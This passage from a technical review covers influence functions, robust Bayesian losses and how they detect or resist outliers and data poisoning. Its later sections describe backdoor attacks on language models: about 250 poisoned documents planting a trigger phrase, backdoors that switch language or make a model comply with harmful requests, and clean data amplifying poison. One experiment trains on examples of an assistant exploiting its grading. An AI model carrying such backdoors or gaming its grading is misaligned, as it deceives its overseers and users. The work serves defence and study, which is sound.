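- Retraining usually starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes movement away from the trained ones.
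- Damping holds the predicted solution close to the trained weights, and retraining has no such restraint.
- The original training may have stopped before reaching a minimum, in which case retraining also carries on with the unfinished optimisation.

The example with ten readings shows how misleading unfinished training can be. Ten steps of gradient descent gave a mean of 0.649. If we then delete a reading of exactly 1, hold λ fixed and take ten more steps, the mean rises to 0.872. The deleted reading equalled the average and so had no effect on the optimum, which means the whole change comes from the extra training.

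Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For the deletion of a point z from a network with trained weights θ_s, it is the minimiser of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) - \frac1n\,\ell(\theta,z) + \frac c2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data. With squared error, D_i is proportional to the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term removes the loss at z, and the third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, the trained weights would minimise the objective even if training had stopped early.

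In networks trained on handwritten digits, 20 random points were deleted from the training data, one at a time. The table shows how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
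| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would have a standard error of about 0.23, so most of the retraining correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. The PBRF correlations clearly differ from zero, but they are somewhat weaker when computed on ranks. For LeNet, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.52, so a few large effects probably account for much of the agreement.

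Across a wider range of tasks, the three differences in procedure were much larger than the solver and linearisation errors. The linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data, but unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. Basu and colleagues also found that retraining from scratch and from the trained weights gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the choice of starting point was one of the main sources of mismatch.

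The PBRF has since become a common reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats it as the quantity that influence functions approximate in non-converged or non-convex models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures the accuracy of group influence against the PBRF instead of retraining, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formula. The PBRF is a reasonable reference for comparing solvers or finding points that the current network depends on. But agreement with it doesn't show how a bad point affected a network trained from scratch, which is usually what someone worried about contaminated data wants to know.

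Other researchers have tried to reduce the mismatch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) addresses the solver error by iteratively refining the EK-FAC approximation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) instead approximates the unrolled derivative, which depends on the learning-rate schedule and on when each point appeared in training. This method doesn't require the model to have converged, but the effect of deleting a point from any single run may still be noisy.

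### Random seeds

Two networks trained on identical data usually differ because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. If deleting a point has a much smaller effect than changing the seed, a single retraining mostly measures the effect of the seed.

Suppose the true effects of deleting different points have a standard deviation one-tenth as large as the standard deviation between retraining runs. Even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with measurements from one run per point. Averaging 100 runs per point would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 400 would raise it to 0.89.

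Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small network trained on the concrete data. With single runs, the correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, it approached 90%. They conclude that leave-one-out prediction is noisy but still works. Their predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so the result doesn't directly validate the Hessian formula. The result does show that a near-zero correlation from single runs is weak evidence against a method, though hundreds of runs per deleted point would be infeasible for a large model.

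The *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) gets a stronger signal by removing many points at once. The experimenter retrains on random subsets of the training data and predicts the result for each subset by summing the influences of the points in it. The score for each test point is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results across subsets, and the experimenter averages these scores over test points.

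The subsets used to compute the LDS often leave out half the data or more, so the score tests extrapolation well beyond a change to one point. It also ignores scale, because multiplying every prediction by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that predictions from approximate Hessians are often wrong by a large factor even when they correlate well with real changes. A good LDS alone is therefore not enough to tell how much damage one bad point did.

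### Changes in the distribution of trained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions of training outcomes, an approach they call *distributional training data attribution*. They distinguish a point's effect on the mean of some output from its effect on the variance, and measure the overall change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

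These measures can pick out different points. In a regression with one input, deleting one training point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but greatly increased the disagreement between runs. Among random subsets of the concrete training data, the top tenth by effect on the mean shared 47% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% with the top tenth by effect on the variance. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

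Predicting the change in variance was also harder. Of the methods they compared, only unrolled differentiation captured that change. The ordinary LDS can't detect this failure because it measures only the mean, so they recommend a version based on the Wasserstein distance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also analyse a Gibbs distribution with a flat prior, although training outcomes are not draws from a Bayesian posterior. They prove that, as this distribution concentrates on the minima of the loss, the best smooth way to approximate the distribution for slightly changed data is to shift each sample by the classical influence function. The proof covers only small changes and assumes, among other things, that the changed point has the same loss at every global minimum.

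### Sampling around one trained network

Kreer and colleagues apply the covariance identity to large networks by sampling only near one set of trained weights θ̂. In the notation used here, their *local Bayesian influence function* is based on the distribution

$$q(\theta) \propto \exp\Big\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(\theta,x)] - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big\}$$

The *localisation strength* κ determines how close the samples stay to θ̂. To draw them, Kreer and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

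$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\big[\lambda\,\hat g(\theta) + \kappa(\theta-\hat\theta)\big] + N(0,\eta I)$$

Here η is the step size and ĝ is the average gradient on a small random batch of training data. The first term in the bracket moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards θ̂, and the noise spreads the samples out. At every step, the software records the loss on each training and test point of interest. The covariance between two points' recorded losses, with its sign reversed, estimates how upweighting one would change the loss on the other.

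#### Retraining results

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 400 draws to compute the influence of training images on the loss for each of 10,000 test images, then trained 100 new networks on random subsets and calculated the LDS. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different seeds.

The local method scored about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better when there were few candidate training images and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when there were many. Both methods consistently scored higher than *GradSim* and *TRAK*, which need less compute. GradSim takes the inner product of two points' loss gradients, and TRAK compares compressed gradients after adjusting for their covariance. TRAK normally averages over several trained models, but this comparison used only one. EK-FAC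 was about five times faster than the local method.

The scores varied considerably between seeds, even though the local method and EK-FAC agreed closely within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture the real effects of training examples. Their formula for the score is also a problem, because it ranks the test images within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each test image. If the experiments followed this formula, a method could score well partly by identifying which test images are hard.

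The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, on random halves of 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia and predicted the loss on 256 others:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Even the best of these correlations is weak. The local method's 0.110 is probably optimistic, because it was the highest score from a wide search over the method's settings.

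#### Cost for larger models

EK-FAC's preparatory step for Pythia-2.8B produced 41 GiB of stored results. After that step, additional queries take relatively little compute. The local method needs no such preparation, but every draw requires computing the loss of every training and test point under study. The local method therefore has the advantage when the model is large and the queries are few, and when measuring the influence of each token (a word or part of a word) on each other token.

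In a timing comparison, Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 prompt-completion pairs, using 2,000 draws. For the largest Pythia models, the local method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same peak GPU memory. They did not retrain models of this size, so the comparison does not test accuracy. When they inspected the sequences each method ranked highest for one completion by Pythia-2.8B, neither ranking was easy to interpret.

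#### Temperature and localisation

The local method avoids the structural assumptions of EK-FAC but depends on good sampling. SGLD's usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks, whose loss is flat in many directions. If the sampler is biased, more draws reduce the noise in the covariance estimate but don't remove the bias.

Even with perfect sampling, the computed influence depends on λ and κ, which are part of its definition. Its leading term is the classical formula with damping c = κ/λ in the averaged objective. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, λ was 200 and κ was 10,000, so c was 50. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their small network. For the mean of the ten readings, with the localising term in place of the prior, a stray reading of 11 would have its influence cut from 10 to 0.196 by damping of 50.

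In directions where the curvature is far below 50, the leading term is nearly proportional to GradSim. The local method still beat GradSim on CIFAR-10, so it must have captured something GradSim misses, perhaps from sharply curved directions or higher-order terms. In the Pythia-14M test, κ/λ was 62.5, yet the local method scored well below GradSim. Sampling noise may explain this. If two losses have a correlation of 0.02 under the local posterior, the standard error of the covariance estimate is 1.4 times the covariance even with 1,200 independent draws.

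The settings could affect the sign of an influence as well as its size. The local method predicted that giving more weight to pictures of oranges would reduce the loss on a test image of a lemon, while EK-FAC predicted the opposite. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, since oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell fruits apart. They have not yet tested this by varying the settings systematically. The LDS was stable over a wide range of settings on CIFAR-10, provided that the sampler converged and they discarded the first 100 steps, but it was not stable in the language experiment.

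### Removing a little data from a sampled posterior

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian principles to derive a general equation for a model's sensitivity to its training data, with several existing measures as special cases. The paper reports that sensitivities estimated during training accurately predict how well the model will do on unseen data. This is useful evidence, but it's a less demanding test than predicting the effect of each point, since errors on individual points can cancel in an overall measure.

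For conventional statistical models, MCMC can often sample the posterior well enough to separate the error in the derivative from the error in extrapolating it. Nguyen and colleagues do this in their search for small, influential groups of observations. In one example, a trial of microcredit in Mexico, an analyst might conclude from the posterior mean that microcredit reduces business profits. The search tests whether dropping a few observations would change that conclusion.

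One method uses the block bootstrap to put an interval around the predicted effect of removing the most influential group. If the whole interval lies beyond the point where the conclusion changes, the analysis is classed as non-robust. If the interval includes that point, the result is inconclusive and more draws are recommended. The interval covers only the sampling error in the derivative, so checking the extrapolation requires removing the selected group and running MCMC again. If the conclusion changes, the analysis is definitely sensitive to that group. If it doesn't, removing some other group might still reverse it.

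For the mean of a normal model with known variance and a flat prior, the derivative predicts exactly 1 − α times the actual shift when we remove a fraction α of the data. Removing 0.1% of the observations therefore gives an extrapolation error of 0.1% of the actual shift, whichever observations we choose. When we deleted one stray reading from eleven, α was 1/11, so the derivative understated the shift by about 9%.

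There is no such simple rule for hierarchical models. Nguyen and colleagues found conditions under which the derivative does better than predicting no change, but the conditions were hard to interpret. The method's results on these models are mixed, probably because some groups have few observations. Removing 0.1% of the data set could remove half of one group, which is not a small change for that group's parameters.

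## What do these measures reveal about outliers and data poisoning?

An influence function shows which training points a prediction depends on and whether a loss lets one extreme value dominate. Someone who expects typing errors or faulty sensors can use it to choose a loss before any bad data appears.

Data poisoning is a harder test than outliers because an adversary chooses the points, may add many of them, and doesn't have to make them extreme. A bounded influence function limits only the effect of a vanishingly small weight at one location, so it guarantees little about the effect of many well-placed points.

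### Poisoned points that look ordinary

Suppose the ten readings are all very close to 1 and an adversary adds a reading of 2.5. Its residual is 1.5. The Huber loss with c = 1.345 keeps 90% of the score this reading would have under squared error, and the β loss with β = 0.1 keeps 89%. Tukey's loss gives a reading of 11 no influence, but it keeps 81% of the score for the reading of 2.5.

Under the Huber loss, an adversary can add plausible readings and still get most of the shift that extreme ones produce. Five added readings of 11 raise the posterior mean from 0.99 to about 1.66, and five added readings of 2.5 raise it to about 1.49. The readings of 2.5 also raise it to about 1.49 under squared error, so the Huber loss gives almost no protection against them.

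No loss could fully solve this problem, because a loss that ignored readings of 2.5 would also ignore many genuine ones. Robustness to outliers protects against points that are improbable under the model, and an adversary can avoid using such points.

### How much bad data a posterior can tolerate

The *breakdown point* measures robustness to a finite amount of bad data. Marusic and colleagues define it for a posterior as the smallest fraction of observations whose replacement can move the posterior arbitrarily far in 2-Wasserstein distance. Unlike total variation, this distance has no upper limit. It grows without limit if the means of the two distributions move apart without limit, and it stays finite if their means and variances stay finite. The posterior mean and variance are therefore enough to find the breakdown point.

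For ordinary Bayes with normal noise the breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible value, because one reading can drag the mean anywhere. For a symmetric convex loss with a bounded score, the answer depends on the tails of the prior:

| Prior | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1/2 |
| Exponential tails, such as a Laplace prior | at least 1/2, approaching 1/2 as n grows |
| Lighter tails, such as a normal prior | none |

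Each score can be treated as a force on θ. Under the Huber loss, no reading pulls harder than c, however far away it is. While the bad readings are a minority, the good ones can always exert a stronger total pull. When half the readings are bad, the forces cancel, and with a flat prior the posterior can spread out towards the bad readings without limit. A Laplace prior adds a constant pull towards its centre, which can outweigh a few extra bad readings. A normal prior's pull grows in proportion to the distance from its centre, so it eventually balances any finite number of readings, and the posterior cannot move arbitrarily far even if an adversary replaces all the data.

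The guarantee "cannot be broken" is weaker than it sounds. The table shows what happens under the Huber loss and the N(0, 10) prior when an adversary replaces some of the ten readings with extremely distant ones. The middle column extrapolates from the influence function, which is 1.32 for any distant reading.

| Readings replaced | Posterior mean predicted from the influence function | Actual posterior mean |
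|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 134.5 |

The derivative works well for one bad reading and tolerably for three, but it doesn't predict the jump between five and six, where the bad readings become a majority. The formal breakdown point doesn't capture this jump either, because 134.5 is finite.

Bounded losses such as Tukey's are also impossible to break if the prior has a finite mean and variance. The proof bounds the posterior average of |θ| by its prior average times e^{2nC}, where C is the largest possible loss of one point. For ten readings and the usual Tukey threshold, this factor is about 10³², so the bound has no practical value. Marusic and colleagues consider unbreakability undesirable, because a posterior that stays in place regardless of the data can't reveal a catastrophic failure. They recommend robust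 losses that keep growing, however slowly. One example is the random-weights loss, which has a breakdown point of at least 1/2 if the prior on the weights has a shape parameter above 2.

Other choices can lower the breakdown point. It is only 10% in a regression for the 90th percentile of the response with a flat prior. All these results concern how far a posterior can move in the worst case, whereas an adversary may want only a small change in a particular direction.

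### Estimating the contaminated fraction

Neither the influence function nor the breakdown point measures what fraction of a data set is contaminated. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* proposes a method called *Hölder–Bayes* that estimates this fraction together with the model. In its default form, the method replaces the model's density p in the β loss with (1 − ε)p, which integrates to less than one, and learns a joint posterior over θ and ε. The user does not have to describe the outliers.

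For a fixed θ, the value of ε that minimises the loss is

$$\hat\varepsilon(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)^\beta}{\int p(x\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dx}$$

as long as this lies between zero and one. The denominator is the average of p^β that we would expect if all the data came from the model. Distant outliers add almost nothing to the numerator, so if a fifth of the data are distant outliers, the ratio is about 0.8 and the estimate is about 0.2.

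The estimate is accurate only if the outliers lie where the model's density is low. The paper measures this with the *tail overlap*, ρ, which is the average of p^β over the outlier distribution. If the true fraction is ε₀ and C is the denominator above, then with unlimited data and the correct θ the estimate is ε₀(1 − ρ/C). For readings with unit noise around θ = 1 and β = 0.5, a true fraction of 20% gives these estimates:

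| Location of the bad readings | Estimated fraction |
|---|---|
| 11 | 20% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0% |

The method therefore misses most of the poisoned readings at 2.5 and all of those at 1.5. Bad readings within about 0.9 standard deviations of θ even count as evidence that the data are clean.

The tail overlap also controls the bias. If the loss is strongly convex near its optimum, the squared distance between the best-fitting pair (θ, ε) and the true pair is at most a constant times ε₀ρ. Unlike a result about derivatives, this bound holds even when a large fraction of the data is contaminated, so 40% contamination causes little bias if the overlap is tiny.

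For each posterior draw of ε and θ, Hölder–Bayes flags the nε observations that are least probable under θ as suspicious. A point's *frequency of detection* is the share of draws for which the method flags it. This is not the probability that the point is contaminated, because the method has no model of contaminated points.

The experiments used outliers that were easy to tell apart from the clean data. In a simulated regression with 1,000 training points and unit noise, the contaminated responses were shifted upwards by 6. With 40% contamination, the average prediction error on clean data was 2.60 for ordinary Bayes and 2.32 for a Student t model, but stayed near the noise level of 1 for Hölder–Bayes. A posterior based on the γ loss did about as well as Hölder–Bayes but doesn't estimate the fraction of contaminated points. The average Hölder–Bayes estimate of that fraction was 0.399. On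 clean data, where the true fraction is zero, the average estimate was about 0.035, and about 0.061 in another simulation, so a small estimate is weak evidence of contamination.

The next table gives results for three public regression data sets, after the researchers added errors averaging six standard deviations to about 20% of the training responses. The last column measures how well detection frequency ranks contaminated points above clean ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

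| Data set | Error, ordinary Bayes | Error, Hölder–Bayes | Estimated fraction | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.569 | 0.966 | 0.240 | 0.924 |
| kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.384 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.999 |
| pumadyn-32fh (robot arm) | 0.0452 | 0.0270 | 0.209 | 0.999 |

On the housing data the improvement is unreliable. The error had a standard deviation of 0.529 across five splits, largely because one split had an extreme input, and the test log-likelihood was slightly worse than with ordinary Bayes. The estimated fraction ε also exceeded 20%, probably because a linear model with normal noise fits some genuine houses badly. The paper therefore interprets ε as the share of the data that this model can't explain. On the two robot-arm data sets, deleting the flagged points and refitting ordinary Bayes gave almost the same error as deleting the points known to be bad.

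### Attacks that use only genuine data

An adversary may not need to invent data to poison a Bayesian analysis. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) studied an attacker who can only delete or duplicate genuine observations. The attacker knows the data and the model, and tries to bring the analyst's posterior close to a chosen target with a limited number of changes.

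One of their tests used the Mexican microcredit trial that Nguyen and colleagues also analysed. The original posterior mean for the effect on profits was −4.71, with a 95% interval that extended slightly above zero. After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the data, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who saw only the second result would probably conclude that microcredit raises profits.

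The second test used Boston house prices. Changing about 7% of the 404 observations reduced the estimated effect of the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an analyst who checked only that coefficient would not have noticed the altered data.

Every remaining observation in these attacks is real, so there are no false values to detect. Removing duplicates would undo part of the damage, but it might also remove genuine repeated observations, and it can't restore observations the attacker deleted. Both models used normal noise, which gives extreme observations a lot of influence. A robust loss might have made the attacks harder, though the two tests don't show by how much.

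Carreau and colleagues also included a baseline that ranks the observations once, using derivatives at the original data. With larger numbers of changes, this baseline overshot the target, while methods that accounted for earlier changes came closer. We should expect this if the influence of a point depends on which other points are present.

### Detecting hidden behaviour in a trained model

Attackers often poison data to create a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the local Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues to detect such behaviour in deployed models. Their method doesn't require access to the training data, but it does require a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves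 normally.

The method samples weights near the trained ones and measures how the losses on the trusted examples and on a new input vary together. The correct output for the new input is unknown, so the method computes the loss on the model's own output. If the loss on the new input has little correlation with the losses on trusted examples, the method flags the input. The researchers use correlations because anomalous inputs tend to have losses that vary a lot, which can dominate a covariance. They argue that a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space along which the loss on trusted examples barely changes.

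The tests on image classifiers covered 25 combinations of attack and data set, with 5% of the training data poisoned. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. The best new method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Comparing all the test inputs with each other raised the average to 0.97. When only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, the new method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, so neither helped much. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the highest score.

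The method did better on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. It ranked triggered inputs above normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal activations, while the best of those detectors scored 0.910.

This is good evidence that influence functions contain useful information about poisoning, but the method identifies suspicious inputs to a trained model, not the training points responsible. It also takes much more computation than reading activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs little computation, then using theirs for confirmation. They report that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger.

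### Data held by several parties

In *federated learning*, several parties, called clients, train a shared model without sharing their data. Each client sends updates to a central server, which combines them. *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2025) extends robust posteriors to this setting. Each client first removes its own earlier contribution from the current shared posterior, so that its data aren't counted twice. It then minimises a robust loss plus a divergence from the resulting distribution.

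They prove that if every client's loss satisfies a bounded-influence condition, the server's posterior also has bounded influence. The theorem requires KL penalties and a search over all distributions. In an example with seven clients, they moved a single outlier at one client further and further away. The server's posterior kept moving under the log loss but moved only a limited distance under the robust losses.

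They also trained neural networks on handwritten digits after changing 10% of the training labels. With ten clients, the robust method classified 97.50% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.56% for the corresponding method with the log loss and KL divergence. With three clients, the figures were 98.13% and 96.68%. These are the best results over the course of training, so they overstate the performance of every method.

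In these tests, the clients followed the protocol, but some of their data were bad. A malicious client could ignore the robust loss and send any update, which the server would add to the others. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Mildner and colleagues leave it to future work and suggest replacing the sum with a more robust way of combining updates. They also warn that robust methods may discard rare but genuine observations, including those from minority groups.

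### A fixed number of poisoned documents

If the influence function stays about the same as the data set grows, a fixed number of poisoned points should matter less. With m bad points among n good ones, ε is m/(n + m), so the first-order effect shrinks roughly like 1/n. For the mean of the readings, one stray reading of 11 moves the posterior mean by 0.90 when there are ten good readings, but by only 0.01 when there are a thousand.

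In experiments on language models, however, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed about the same as the amount of clean data grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

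In smaller experiments, the researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and with one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In each case, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The regression with the unused second feature suggests why the 1/n rule fails. Let the second feature be the trigger. It is zero in all n clean examples, and m poisoned examples have a second feature of 1, a first feature of 0 and a response of 5. Under ordinary Bayes with the N(0, 10) prior, the posterior mean of the second coefficient is

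$$\frac{5m}{m + 0.1}$$

which does not depend on n. One poisoned example gives 4.55, whether there are ten clean examples or ten billion. The clean data never contain the trigger, so they can't counteract what the poisoned data teach about it. The influence function does reflect this. Only the prior provides curvature for the second coefficient, and in the averaged objective its weight is 1/n, so the influence is 50n. Multiplying by ε, which is about 1/n, gives an effect of about 50 at any n. This is far too large, but it correctly doesn't fade. The 1/n rule assumes that the clean data constrain the direction in which the poison pushes.

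Nothing in this linear regression example corresponds to the failure of 100 poisoned documents to backdoor a language model. The example also can't explain why the order of the data matters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, whereas a posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data.

Whether influence reveals poisoning also depends on the text used to measure it. These models behaved normally without the trigger, so the poisoned documents would probably have almost no influence on an ordinary test set. A defender would have to measure their influence on text that contains the trigger, but usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

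Even with the right quantity, testing points one at a time can miss poisoned examples. Suppose the regression has two of them and its coefficient is 4.76. Deleting either one lowers the coefficient by only 0.22, because the other remains. Deleting both lowers it by 4.76, eleven times the sum of the separate effects. With 250 poisoned examples, deleting any one changes the coefficient by only 0.000008, so each looks harmless.

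### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 number sequences written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The sequences contained no German, but all the prompts included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar sequences from the original model, whose prompts included other names or none, a model fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German to 72.0% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

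They found the same effect in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then tested whether the patch also worked on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training without clean images of 0 to 4, the network classified 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. The additional data therefore strengthened the patch's effect only when it showed the poisoned digits without the patch.

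In a third experiment, the training examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work is graded, under a system prompt that asked for this. Fine-tuning on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were ordinary, so testing the suspicious examples separately would have made them seem almost harmless.

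Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. The penalty favours attributing the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule this out and leave the trigger as the explanation. If the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, the strength of the backdoor is

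$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are the strengths of the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76, and the clean examples alone would give zero. Almost the whole effect comes from the combination.

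We can also differentiate L to find the influence of a single example. The derivative with respect to n_p is cL²/n_p², so adding the clean data makes each poisoned example about 570 times as influential. The derivative with respect to n_c is also positive, so an influence function would correctly show that the clean examples strengthen the backdoor. Deleting the training points with the most harmful influence might therefore remove clean examples as well as poisoned ones.

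The regression does not explain all the results. A second language model learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, which should be impossible under the formula. The effect also disappeared in the number-sequence experiment when the researchers replaced their adaptive optimiser with plain gradient descent, so it depends on how training proceeds as well as on the objective. The language experiments used two small models, and most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights.

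A first-order estimate adds up the influences of separate points, so it leaves out interactions like these. The second-order terms include one for every pair of points, and the German experiment has 500 million pairs of one poisoned and one clean example, too many to check by retraining. Comparing training runs with and without a whole source of data, while keeping the rest of the training mixture in place, is more practical. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing the data, but they have not yet tested this.
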